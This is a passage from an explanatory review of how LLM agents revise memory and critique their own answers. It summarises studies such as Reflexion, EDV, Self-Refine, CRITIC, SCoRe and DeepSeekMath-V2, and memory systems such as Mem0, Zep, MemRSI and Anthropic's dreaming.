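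| HumanEval (programming) | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The explanation is plausible and fits the Rust experiment, but the table supports it only weakly. The HotpotQA row counts questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven trials, which is not the same as repeating a reflection. Shopping and programming also differ in many ways besides their feedback.

Repetition might simply be a sign that a task is hard. To check, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen tasks and wiped the memory before each trial. The agent solved two of them on the first trial, though with its memory it had needed seven trials for one and eight for the other. It failed the other 14 within the ten trials allowed, so the researchers attribute those failures mainly to the model's limited ability. Only two tasks therefore support the claim that memory did harm.

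They also tried two repairs. In the first, the model had to quote the failed step, state its cause and write a new plan. The agent then solved the same two tasks as it did when its memory was wiped. In the second, a program searched the record of the attempt for repeated actions and actions that produced the response "Nothing happens", and added these failures to the reflection prompt. With this repair, 134 of 156 reflections (86 per cent) named the right object, the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. The new prompt also repeated the task description and told the model to name exact objects, which probably accounts for much of the rise in correct mentions. A similar repair on the four frozen HumanEval problems gained one solution and lost another.

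With gpt-4o-mini and ordinary reflection, the agent named the right object in all 142 of its reflections. But it solved only two of the 16 tasks, and its repetition rate of 0.53 was still above the threshold for frozen memory. It also made new mistakes, such as copying the numbered plans from its reflections into the game as actions.

The figure of zero in 121 may be unreliable. Dixit and colleagues say that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten trials, but they also list the number of trials each task took to solve, and 12 of those numbers are below ten. If the list is right, the agent solved those 12 tasks with notes that named only wrong objects, which is hard to believe. A simple explanation would be that the logs are numbered differently from the task files that supplied the object names. Dixit and colleagues describe no check for this, and none of their new runs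 repeats gpt-3.5-turbo's ordinary reflections, which would show whether the wrong objects return.

In the closest later study, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) ran Reflexion and ExpeL with three newer models. They measured success on new tasks but did not check which objects the reflections named, so the study is not a replication. Reflexion beat plain ReAct in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, although in one the margin was only 0.3 points. With Gemma 4 31B on ALFWorld, it raised success from 72.7 to 98.0 per cent. ExpeL did worse than ReAct in three combinations, the worst being Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, where it completed 7.2 per cent of tasks and ReAct completed 29.3. Post-mortems are therefore often useful with stronger models, but a shared list of rules can still greatly reduce success.

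### Why a false lesson lasts

An agent that avoids an action gets no evidence about what the action would do. Du gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that an interface always returns errors when called with a certain parameter. It stops making that call, so it never sees the call succeed. Du calls this self-reinforcing error and considers it the central risk of reflective memory.

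The upload rule works the same way. Suppose whole uploads now succeed, and the agent ignores its rule on one large file in 50. It will handle 50 large files, on average, before it discovers the mistake. If it always follows the rule, it will never discover the mistake. The opposite mistake is much easier to correct, since an agent that wrongly believes the service accepts files of any size will find out the first time it sends one that is too big.

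Following the rule can seem to confirm it. When the agent splits a 40 MB file into five parts, all five uploads succeed. In a system like ExpeL, a model that read a batch of these successes could reasonably vote for the rule, even though the file would have uploaded without being split.

The tomato case, if the logs are sound, has a different cause. That agent kept acting and failing, although it was given the correct task every time. Reflexion gives the model its old reflections when it writes a new one, so the model can copy a mistaken account of the task from one trial to the next. More evidence does not help if the model interprets it using the same mistaken account.

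Wang and colleagues describe another way errors can spread. A lesson influences an attempt, the scaffold stores a record of the attempt, and the model later draws a new lesson from that record. Deleting the first lesson leaves the record and any lessons drawn from it in place. The evidence for this spread is a set of associations between earlier and later lessons, which do not prove that one caused the other.

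Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that false lessons change behaviour. They took customer-service tasks for which the agent, running MiniMax-M2.1, had retrieved a lesson that human annotators had judged false. They ran the tasks 60 times with the lesson, 60 times without it, and 60 times with a corrected version.

| Retrieved lesson | Repeated the error | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
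| False lesson kept | 50% | 40% |
| False lesson removed | 30% | 55% |
| False lesson corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent still made the error in 30 per cent of runs without the lesson, so the model was already prone to it. That may be why a correction helped more than removing the lesson. These were selected cases in which retrieval had already returned the false lesson, so the figures do not show how often false lessons cause harm overall.

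An agent that follows bad advice cannot always recover. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) gave web agents memories that recommended plausible but wrong actions. Many agents later returned to the kind of actions they would have taken without the memory, but by then they had submitted the wrong form or closed a window they needed.

### Making the model cite its evidence

One remedy is to require every reflection to cite the records that support it, as the characters in Generative Agents do. Du suggests that a model which has to point to three concrete failures is less likely to call an interface unreliable without grounds. *RSIAgent* puts a related demand into its prompt, telling the agent to make causal claims only where its evidence supports them and to preserve uncertainty elsewhere. (A store could also attach a degree of confidence to each lesson.)

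Citing evidence helps prevent invented claims but does much less to prevent bad inferences. The coding agent could cite a real failure for its 10 MB limit. The upload did fail and the file was 12 MB, but the agent was wrong to infer from those facts that a size limit was the cause. The cited evidence may also be unrepresentative, as Du says.

Citations are more useful later. If the agent learns that an expired token caused the failure, it can find and reconsider every lesson that cites that failure. It cannot do this with ExpeL's rules, which by design do not mention the attempts behind them.

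### Separating the writer from the judge

In Reflexion and ReasoningBank, the agent that made a mistake may also be the one to explain it. It may then store a lesson that endorses its own error, which Zhu and colleagues call a "Self-Confirmation Trap". In their example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it performed the steps in the wrong order, and it stores a lesson to reorder them and pay with the certificate again.

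EDV divides the work among three models. Two of them each attempt the task twice without seeing the other's work. A third compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. The first two then review each lesson separately, and the scaffold stores it only if both approve. Human annotators, who did not know which system had produced which lesson, counted the traps in lessons from a common set of retail tasks:

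| How the system wrote its lessons | Lessons that endorsed an error |
|---|---|
| One model reflects on its own attempt | 22% |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts by one model | 11% |
| EDV | 5% |

Comparing several attempts seems to account for a good part of the improvement, even when a single model does everything, and the review adds to it. Before review, 80 per cent of EDV's proposed lessons were correct. Of those that both reviewers approved, 96.5 per cent were correct, but the reviewers also rejected 18 per cent of the correct lessons.

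The two models apparently did not tend to pass the same wrong lessons on this set, although that is a risk with two reviewers. One passed 40 per cent of the wrong lessons and the other passed 32 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, about 13 per cent would get past both (0.40 × 0.32), and the observed figure was 12 per cent.

Better lessons also led to better results on new tasks. On customer-service tasks that the agents had not practised, a single model's reflections on its own attempts barely helped, raising average success from 76.4 per cent with no memory to 76.5 per cent. EDV reached 85.1 per cent. The review step accounts for only part of the improvement, since adding it to the rest of EDV raised success on familiar retail tasks from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent.

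EDV's reviewers read the existing evidence but run no new tests, so separating them from the writer helps only when that evidence reveals the mistake. Suppose all four upload attempts used the same expired token and the service reported each failure without giving a reason. Both reviewers might well approve the lesson about file size. Sending a small file with the same token would expose the error, but no step in EDV calls for such a test. Zhu and colleagues also froze the memory before evaluating it, so their results do not cover lessons that have become outdated.

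### Keeping the records and discarding the lessons

Wang and colleagues propose storing no lessons. Their system, Anti-Persistence, records every attempt and its outcome. For each new task, it retrieves similar attempts and either shows them to the model directly or has the model write advice based on them. It discards the advice when the task ends. This agent completed an average of 59.9 per cent of new tasks across three models and three benchmarks, compared with 53.5 per cent for an agent that stored only attempts and 49.0 per cent for one that stored only lessons.

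They also tested a variant that stored the advice for later retrieval. Discarding the advice worked better in all four comparisons. The gain was largest for the weakest combination, Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, where success was 54.7 per cent with the advice discarded and 26.7 per cent with it stored. For Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks, the figures were 96.0 and 92.7 per cent, so storing lessons may reduce a stronger model's success rate much less.

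In belief-base terms, the base no longer contains the lesson. The agent stores "the 12 MB upload failed" and "the access token had expired", and decides how to handle a large file only when it has one to send. If retrieval returns both records, the agent has no reason to infer a size limit, and there is no stored rule about splitting files to mislead it. But if the agent has already spent weeks splitting files, the store will also contain many successful split uploads, and the model could infer the old rule from them again.

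## Self-critique: revising an answer without changing memory

Before the coding agent uploads a 40 MB file, its scaffold can have the model criticise and rewrite the upload plan. This can change the agent's current action without changing the notes it will read later.

### Drafting, criticising and rewriting

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model do all the work in a loop:

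1. Draft. The model reads the input x and writes an answer y₀.
2. Criticise. The same model reads x and y₀ with a different prompt and writes feedback fb₀. The prompt contains examples of feedback that names a faulty passage and suggests a fix.
3. Rewrite. The model reads everything so far and writes y₁.

The scaffold repeats the last two steps until the feedback contains a signal to stop, or for at most four rounds. Each rewrite is

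yₜ₊₁ = M(p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

where M is the model, p is the rewriting prompt and ‖ joins pieces of text. The earlier drafts and criticisms are there so that the model doesn't repeat a mistake, but they last only as long as the prompt does.

The self-critique loop worked well where quality was a matter of preference. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first drafts 74.6 per cent of the time. On maths problems, the loop raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the maths answers was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of the answers were wrong.

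*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) adds a step before the criticism, in which the model consults a tool. For a factual question, the model writes a search query, and the scaffold pastes an extract from the top result into the prompt. For a maths problem that the model has answered with a program, the scaffold runs the program and shows the model the result. The model then uses the extract or result to criticise its answer.

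Gou and colleagues tested what the search engine contributed by removing it and having the model write the "evidence" itself. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model | First answer | Critique without search | Critique with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |

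Most of the improvement on factual questions came from the search results, but tool use mattered less in maths. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, gpt-3.5-turbo gained 5.7 points with the tool and 4.5 without it.

### A better plan and the same old notes

Suppose the coding agent retrieves its two notes, "the upload service rejects files over 10 MB" and "split large files first", and drafts a plan to split the 40 MB file into five parts. The model then writes in its critique that one failed upload is weak evidence of a size limit. It revises the plan to try the whole file first, and the upload succeeds.

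Both notes are still in the store. In the next session the agent retrieves them again and drafts the same plan, and the outcome depends on whether the model happens to repeat its criticism. If the agent used a tool to check the service's documentation during its critique and read that the limit is now 100 MB, it would have good evidence against the old note, but neither Self-Refine nor CRITIC has a step that would record that evidence.

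*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes the agent loop much as Du does, but lists the model's reasoning among the inputs to the memory update. A scaffold can therefore save a critique to memory, as Reflexion does. If it doesn't, self-critique may improve the answer, but it performs no AGM operation on the agent's belief base.

### Early results without outside feedback

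Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could correct their reasoning without being told whether their first answer was right. On 200 problems from GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of self-correction and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent on a set of common-sense questions.

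Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had found gains. Some, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, which keeps a model from changing an answer that is already right. In one of Self-Refine's tasks, writing sentences that contain given concepts, the first prompt was less informative than the feedback prompt. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 per cent on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

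### People and models revise the same answers

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared models with people. In the first pass, each answered a task. In the second, each saw the task again together with an earlier answer, and could keep that answer or change it. The earlier answer was either their own, another person's or another model's. There were three tasks:

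- Film ratings: guess the score from 1 to 10 that accompanied each of 908 film reviews.
- MalAlgoQA: read a maths question and a chosen answer, which may be wrong, and pick which of four explanations leads to it (709 questions).
- TISER: answer questions about the order of events (250 questions, which a separate model marked).

The people were non-expert annotators in India, about 10 to 15 for each task. The table shows the relative change in performance from the first pass to the second, measured by mean squared error for film ratings (a minus sign means a larger error) and by accuracy for the other tasks.

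| | Film ratings | MalAlgoQA | TISER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −5.1% | −1.0% | +1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −11.5% | 0.0% | −1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −29.2% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| GPT-4o | −14.8% | −1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.4% | +0.6% | −3.0% |
| People (average) | +17.8% | +6.0% | +4.7% |

People improved on every task, while the models got worse at rating films and barely changed on the other two. People had more room to improve on film ratings, where their average error after revising was still larger than that of four of the five models before revising. Room for improvement can't explain the MalAlgoQA result, though, because people and Claude both started at 83 per cent, and people rose to 88 while Claude fell to 81.5.

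Tao and colleagues express these changes as an information gain. They ran each model ten times and counted how often it gave the correct answer y*. If p₁(y*) and p₂(y*) are the shares of correct answers in the first and second passes, the gain in bits is

ΔI = log₂ p₂(y*) − log₂ p₁(y*)

A model that gives the right answer in eight runs out of ten before revising and seven afterwards has a gain of about −0.19 bits. For film ratings, the gain is ½ log₂(MSE₁/MSE₂), where MSE₁ and MSE₂ are the mean squared errors before and after revising. Claude's was about −0.18. The gain was close to zero on MalAlgoQA and clearly negative on film ratings for all five models.

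Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this measure restates accuracy and error on a common scale and is not independent evidence. They define the gain as a conditional mutual information, which can never be negative, so the negative values mean that the models' answers got worse, not that the models lost information.

A more useful comparison is between revising and answering again without seeing the first answer. On MalAlgoQA, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude did slightly worse when it revised. All five were significantly worse at rating films when they revised. These results support the paper's description of self-revision as "conditioned re-generation", in which the model produces another answer influenced by the first instead of finding and repairing an error. Claude's result on TISER is an exception. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly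 from revising, but their own table shows Claude's accuracy rising from 53.0 to 54.8 per cent (p = 0.002), which remains significant after correction for the 15 tests they ran.

An appendix repeats the MalAlgoQA test with two newer models, five times each. Accuracy fell slightly for both, from 96.8 to 96.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent for GPT-5.2.

The wording of the prompt explains part of the lost accuracy. The second-pass prompt presented the earlier answer as "another annotator's", even when it was the model's own, and told the model to agree or disagree with it. When Tao and colleagues instead told models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some. Wording also mattered in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which tested five revision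 prompts on 11 open-weight models answering yes-or-no questions about short passages. All five prompts lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while more forceful ones led the models to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

### Telling the model that it was wrong

A model could fail to correct an error because it doesn't detect it or can't produce a better answer. Tao and colleagues tested these possibilities separately. On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. On film ratings, the ratios were between 0.9 and 1.6, so they barely could.

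To test whether the models could find a better answer, the researchers told them whether their first answer was right, but not what the right answer was. Each MalAlgoQA question has four options, so a model that dropped its wrong answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected after the hint |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
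| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |
| Guessing among the other three | 33.3% |

Mistral and Llama did worse than guessing, which can only happen if a model often keeps an answer it has been told is wrong or tends to switch to another wrong one. The hint still raised every model's accuracy above that of self-revision, by between 1.1 and 7.4 points. Much of this gain came from answers that were already right, since the models kept at least 97 per cent of them when told they were right.

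In *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), the outside signal concerned rules. Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy an existing test question. Three of the eight models also judged the results. When a question failed, the model that wrote it explained the failure, gave itself advice and tried again.

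The share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 per cent. But among the retries that failed, 85.4 per cent broke the same rule as before. In one case, o4-mini submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoning that it was not part of the test. After the judges rejected it, the model defended its choice and submitted the riddle again.

A few kinds of violation were so common that failed retries would have matched the original violation 74.7 per cent of the time by chance, only about 11 points below the reported 85.4 per cent. The reported figure also leaves out every retry that succeeded. It is harder to discount the finding that simply trying again, with no written advice, did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice the models gave themselves, so much of the improvement probably came from having a second chance. However, the judges were not very reliable, agreeing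 only moderately with human reviewers (κ = 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Whether a second pass can add information

Tao and colleagues explain their results with a general principle: without external information, a model that rereads its own answer cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right one. The principle rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let C be the true cause of the failed upload, E all the evidence the agent has, and R whatever reasoning the model produces from E. If C influences R only through E, then

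I(C; R) ≤ I(C; E)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reasoning can reveal no more about the cause than the evidence does.

*ResidualAuth* (2026) applies the theorem to agents that have to remember which permissions they hold. It proves that if the stored record has lost some of this information, no amount of reasoning can recover it, whether the model writes out its thoughts, reflects repeatedly or takes a vote among many samples. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) similarly argues that a better model can make fuller use of the history an assistant has of its user but cannot add to it.

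If the coding agent's store contains only "the 12 MB upload failed", the agent can't determine whether a size limit or an expired token caused the failure, however many times it critiques its answer. It has to check something new, such as the token's expiry date.

Self-critique can still help, because the theorem limits what the evidence contains, not how well the model uses it. Suppose the store also contains the notes "access token issued 1 March, valid for 30 days" and "the upload failed on 3 April". The agent now has enough evidence to suspect that the token had expired, and a model that missed the connection in its first draft may well make it in the second, improving its answer without any new evidence.

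Maths problems are the extreme case because the correct answer follows from the question. A reasoner with unlimited time would have no uncertainty after reading the question. The inequality then permits any accuracy up to 100 per cent, so it cannot explain why GPT-4o scores 80 on MalAlgoQA and fails to improve. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces this kind of puzzle to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power, which is built into the standard measures of information. It proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and by that measure computation can create information.

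The theorem also does not predict that film ratings should get worse. A review does not fully determine the score its writer gave, which limits how accurate a guess can be, but a model could keep its first guess forever without violating the theorem. The losses that Tao and colleagues measured come from how particular models respond to particular prompts.

### When checking is easier than solving

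Huang and colleagues asked why a model that could correct itself would not give the right answer in the first place. One reason is that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose a task where this is plainly true, the satisfiability (SAT) problem, in which the model has to assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause in a long formula holds. Finding such an assignment may take a lot of search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

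| Model | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% |

In Stav and colleagues' experiments, models correcting themselves without outside feedback removed about two thirds of their errors and almost never spoiled a correct answer. This contradicts the strong form of Tao and colleagues' principle. On harder reasoning benchmarks the gains were smaller, and in two cases accuracy fell slightly. In one of these benchmarks, models gained more on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify (Spearman's ρ = 0.65), although other models rated how verifiable each subtask was. The experiments did not compare self-correction with an independent second attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra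 computation alone.

Zhang's study helps to reconcile the conflicting results. Let a be the model's accuracy on its first answers, r the share of wrong answers that it repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Revising every answer changes accuracy by

Δ = (1 − a)r − ah

which is positive only when a < r / (r + h). Llama 3.1 8B repaired 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers on GSM8K and spoiled 19.1 per cent of its right ones. Its first answers were right only 17.4 per cent of the time, so it gained 25.5 points. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 90 per cent, it would have lost about 14. (A starting score of 17.4 is very low for this model, which suggests a weak first prompt of the kind Huang and colleagues warned about.)

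Revision therefore helps a strong model only if it rarely changes the model's answers. Zhang found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. He also trained small classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, when the model should revise. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, accuracy stayed at 56.1 per cent with the classifier, but revising everything would have raised it to 83.7. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory.

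### Models trained to correct themselves

Almost all of these experiments prompted an already trained model to reconsider its answers. Training can change both rates in Zhang's formula, as *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed with a method called SCoRe. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the trained model corrected 14.5 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5 per cent before training. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell further, from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent. Its second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, with no outside feedback.

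Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, took the idea much further, with proofs instead of numerical answers. They began with the failure that Madaan and colleagues had seen in ChatGPT. A model that had just written a proof tended to declare it correct, even when a separately trained verifier easily found the flaws. They therefore trained the model to write a proof and then an assessment of it, and rewarded it for both:

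R = 0.76 · R_proof + 0.24 · R_assessment

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof, from 0 to 1. R_assessment is high when the model's own score is close to the verifier's and the flaws it reports are real. The model gets no reward if it ignores the required format. A model that rates a worthless proof as perfect also gets 0. It gets 0.24 if it reports the flaws accurately, and the full 1 only for a sound proof that it rates as sound. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix as many flaws as possible before finishing.

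After training, the model's proofs for problems from the 2024 shortlist of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) improved steadily as it criticised and rewrote them up to seven times. The verifier that had supplied the training rewards also judged these proofs, so this is weaker evidence than the contest results, which human experts graded. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For these contests it generated at least 64 proofs of each problem, assessed each proof 64 times and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. A single model wrote and checked all the proofs, though sampling so many must account for some of the success. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

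Other evidence suggests that ordinary reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, correct themselves less than they appear to. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave eight of these models five sets of maths problems and examined what each model wrote after first reaching an answer. More than 90 per cent of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

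Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on chains of thought that contained either one or six candidate answers. Training on six rather than one raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of that gain came from more accurate first answers, and later corrections added only 0.3 points. Their method counts corrections only after the model has reached a complete answer, so it misses any mistakes the model corrects before then.

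These findings are compatible with those of Shao and colleagues, who rewarded accurate self-assessment directly, whereas training on chains of thought that happen to contain reflection does not. The claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning fairly described the models Huang and colleagues tested in 2023, but it is false in general. However, the successes come from maths, programming and logic, where the question usually contains everything needed to check the answer, unlike a question about why an upload failed.

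In such cases a critique can still help by pointing to the missing evidence. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, built an agent on a 7-billion-parameter model to list the datasets mentioned in 50 research papers. Adding critiques written by the model to simple automatic checks raised the number of records from 165 to 168. This was a single run, and the extra records were not checked for correctness. In one critique the model correctly wrote that it had seen mainly the abstract and introduction of a paper, and it recommended reading the experiments section. The agent could not follow this advice because it had no tool for fetching specific sections.

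## Overwriting, expiring and consolidating stored facts

Ranking the coding agent's notes and criticising its plans both leave "the upload service rejects files over 10 MB" in the store. Many memory systems therefore also compare new information with old notes and change the notes themselves. Like ranking by date, this works better for news of a raised limit than for news of the expired token, because only the raised limit supplies a new value.

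### Mem0's four operations

The original version of Mem0, the memory library mentioned earlier, had an LLM decide what to change. An abstract of the design, *Mem0* (2025), reports that answers based on its memories scored 26 per cent higher than those based on OpenAI's. An independent walk-through of the code, also titled *Mem0*, gives the steps:

1. Extract. An LLM reads the conversation and lists the facts worth keeping.
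2. Fetch. The program embeds each fact and retrieves the five most similar stored memories.
3. Compare. The LLM reads the new facts beside the retrieved memories and chooses operations: ADD a memory, UPDATE one, DELETE one, or NOOP, which changes nothing.
4. Execute. The program applies the choices to the store.

ADD is an expansion, and DELETE removes a sentence from the belief base. UPDATE means only that the program edits a record, so it covers both revision and update, which logicians treat as separate changes.

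Suppose the new fact is "the upload limit is now 100 MB". The old note is on the same subject, so the search will very likely return it, and the LLM can detect the conflict. It then chooses UPDATE, which replaces the old 10 MB limit with the new one.

Now suppose the new fact is "the upload failed because the access token had expired". The search may return five notes about tokens and logins instead of the old note about the size limit. Even if it returns the old note, the two facts are consistent, since a service can have a size limit and also reject expired tokens. The LLM would have to work out that the failed upload was the only evidence for the limit, which isn't in the note. The easy choice is ADD, which leaves both notes in the store.

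### Why Mem0 stopped overwriting

In April 2026, Mem0 replaced the four operations with ADD alone (Mem0, *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm*, 2026). A single LLM call now extracts new facts and leaves old ones unchanged. According to the company, overwriting sometimes erased key information, and deletion sometimes removed facts that mattered later. For example, if a user moves from New York to San Francisco and the assistant keeps only the new city, it cannot tell what "your old neighborhood" refers to.

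*Mem0*, an independent reading of Mem0's open-source code in May 2026, confirmed that the program only inserts new records. Mem0's release notes up to version 2.2.1 list no return to automatic overwriting, although developers can still edit or delete memories themselves and set expiry dates.

The company reports that the new version scored 94.4 on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, up from 67.8. On the benchmark's questions about facts that had changed, it reports a rise from 79.5 to 93.6. The new version also added keyword and entity matching to the search and began storing facts stated by the assistant, which the old version often ignored, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from ending overwriting.

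Mem0's new version still has difficulty with contradictions. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of a million tokens (short pieces of text), it scored 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its lowest score in ten categories. Mem0 gives no BEAM scores for the old version, so overwriting may have done better or worse.

### Giving a fact an end date

A system can keep an old fact and record that it no longer holds. Mem0 added this feature to its hosted service in May 2026. A model gives each new memory a time and a type, such as an event, a plan or an ongoing state. Memories about the same changing fact share an identifier called a state key. When a new state arrives, the program fills in the old state's end date.

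These dates affect only the ranking. The search collects the same candidates as before, then ranks those whose dates suit the question higher. A memory that closely matches the question's subject can still come first, even if its date doesn't suit the question. Mem0 acknowledges that changed facts remain the hardest category for a store that only adds memories, because old memories can appear beside new ones. It plans to flag contradictory time periods but had not yet done so when it announced the feature. The open-source version lacks the feature.

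Zep, another memory service, stores facts as dated links in a graph. According to its documentation, it derives the dates from the time of each message. The 2025 paper that introduced Zep, by Preston Rasmussen and colleagues, describes two timelines. One records when a fact started and stopped being true, and the other records when the system added the fact and stopped treating it as current. When a new fact arrives, an LLM compares it with related facts. If the LLM finds a contradiction, Zep keeps both facts and sets the old one's end date to the new one's start date.

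This is close to ideal for the raised limit, because the agent can find both the current limit and the limit in April, and a developer can see when the agent learned of the change. Zep has the same difficulty with the expired token as the original Mem0 does, because the LLM first has to notice a contradiction, but the two sentences are compatible.

A-MEM, a 2025 research system by Wujiang Xu and colleagues, lets new notes change how the agent describes old ones. Each note contains its original text and an LLM's keywords, tags and short description. When a note arrives, A-MEM finds its nearest neighbours, links it to any that are related, and lets the LLM rewrite their descriptions, keywords and tags. In the upload case, the old note's description might become "an early guess about a failure later traced to an expired token". This would be more useful than a separate note because the agent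 would read the warning with the claim. However, the claim stays in the note, and the LLM may change the description again, rightly or wrongly, each time a new neighbour arrives.

### "It was never true" and "it was true then"

*MemRSI* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a long-term memory has to handle with the example of a user who shows an assistant a photograph of a plant, later corrects the plant's name, and weeks afterwards reports that its condition has changed. The old name was wrong, but the old condition was true at the time, and the user may well ask about it again.

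MemRSI has a memory manager, which is a model that reads each session and edits the store. Its prompt contains a separate rule for each case:

- In a correction, "the old claim was actually wrong". The manager should UPDATE the exact memory that contains it.
- In a historical transition, both states were true at different times. The manager should keep the old memory and ADD a new one that contains both states and the time of the change.

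Using the wrong rule leaves the plant's history incomplete or false. If the manager overwrites the plant's old condition, it can no longer determine whether the plant has improved. If it records the wrong name as a transition, the plant appears to have once been a different species.

Zep's two timelines help distinguish the cases. Suppose the coding agent stored the 10 MB limit on 3 April and learned on 5 June that the limit is not 10 MB.

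| | Operators raised the limit on 1 June | An expired token caused the failure |
|---|---|---|
| When the 10 MB limit was in force | Until 1 June | No evidence that it ever was |
| When the agent believed in it | 3 April to 5 June | 3 April to 5 June |
| What the store should now contain | The old limit, the new limit and the date of the change | The failed upload and its real cause |

The second row is the same in both columns, so the date the agent changed its mind doesn't show whether the change was a correction or a transition. A system that only gives the old note an end date treats every correction as a transition. If asked what the limit was in May, the agent would answer 10 MB in both cases, but it would have no grounds for that answer in the right-hand case.

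MemRSI's rule for corrections suits the plant example better than the token example, because the corrected name replaces the wrong one, while the explanation about the token gives no new upload limit to store. The manager could rewrite the note as "a 12 MB upload failed because the token had expired", or delete it with MemRSI's DELETE operation. Either would remove the unsupported claim without asserting that there is no limit.

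The store has three layers, which hold the current state of each person or thing, a dated history, and individual facts and observations. Every entry links to the conversation it came from, and the system keeps replaced versions in a log. With this structure and no extra training, the manager scored 83.8 on a benchmark of conversations with images, compared with 78.2 when it wrote free-form notes. Liu and colleagues tested the structure as a whole and did not measure how often the manager distinguished corrections from transitions.

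### Dreaming

The designs so far mostly decide what to change when a new fact arrives. Consolidation happens later, between sessions, when a model can look at the whole store. Anthropic launched a version called dreaming on 6 May 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reported. It is a research preview within Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes the process:

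1. The developer supplies an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions.
2. The service makes a copy of the store.
3. A Claude model reads the store and the transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. This usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours.
4. The developer reviews the new store, then attaches it to future sessions or discards it.

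The original store never changes. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let dreaming update an agent's memory without a review, and the transcripts can come from several agents, which helps the model find mistakes the agents share.

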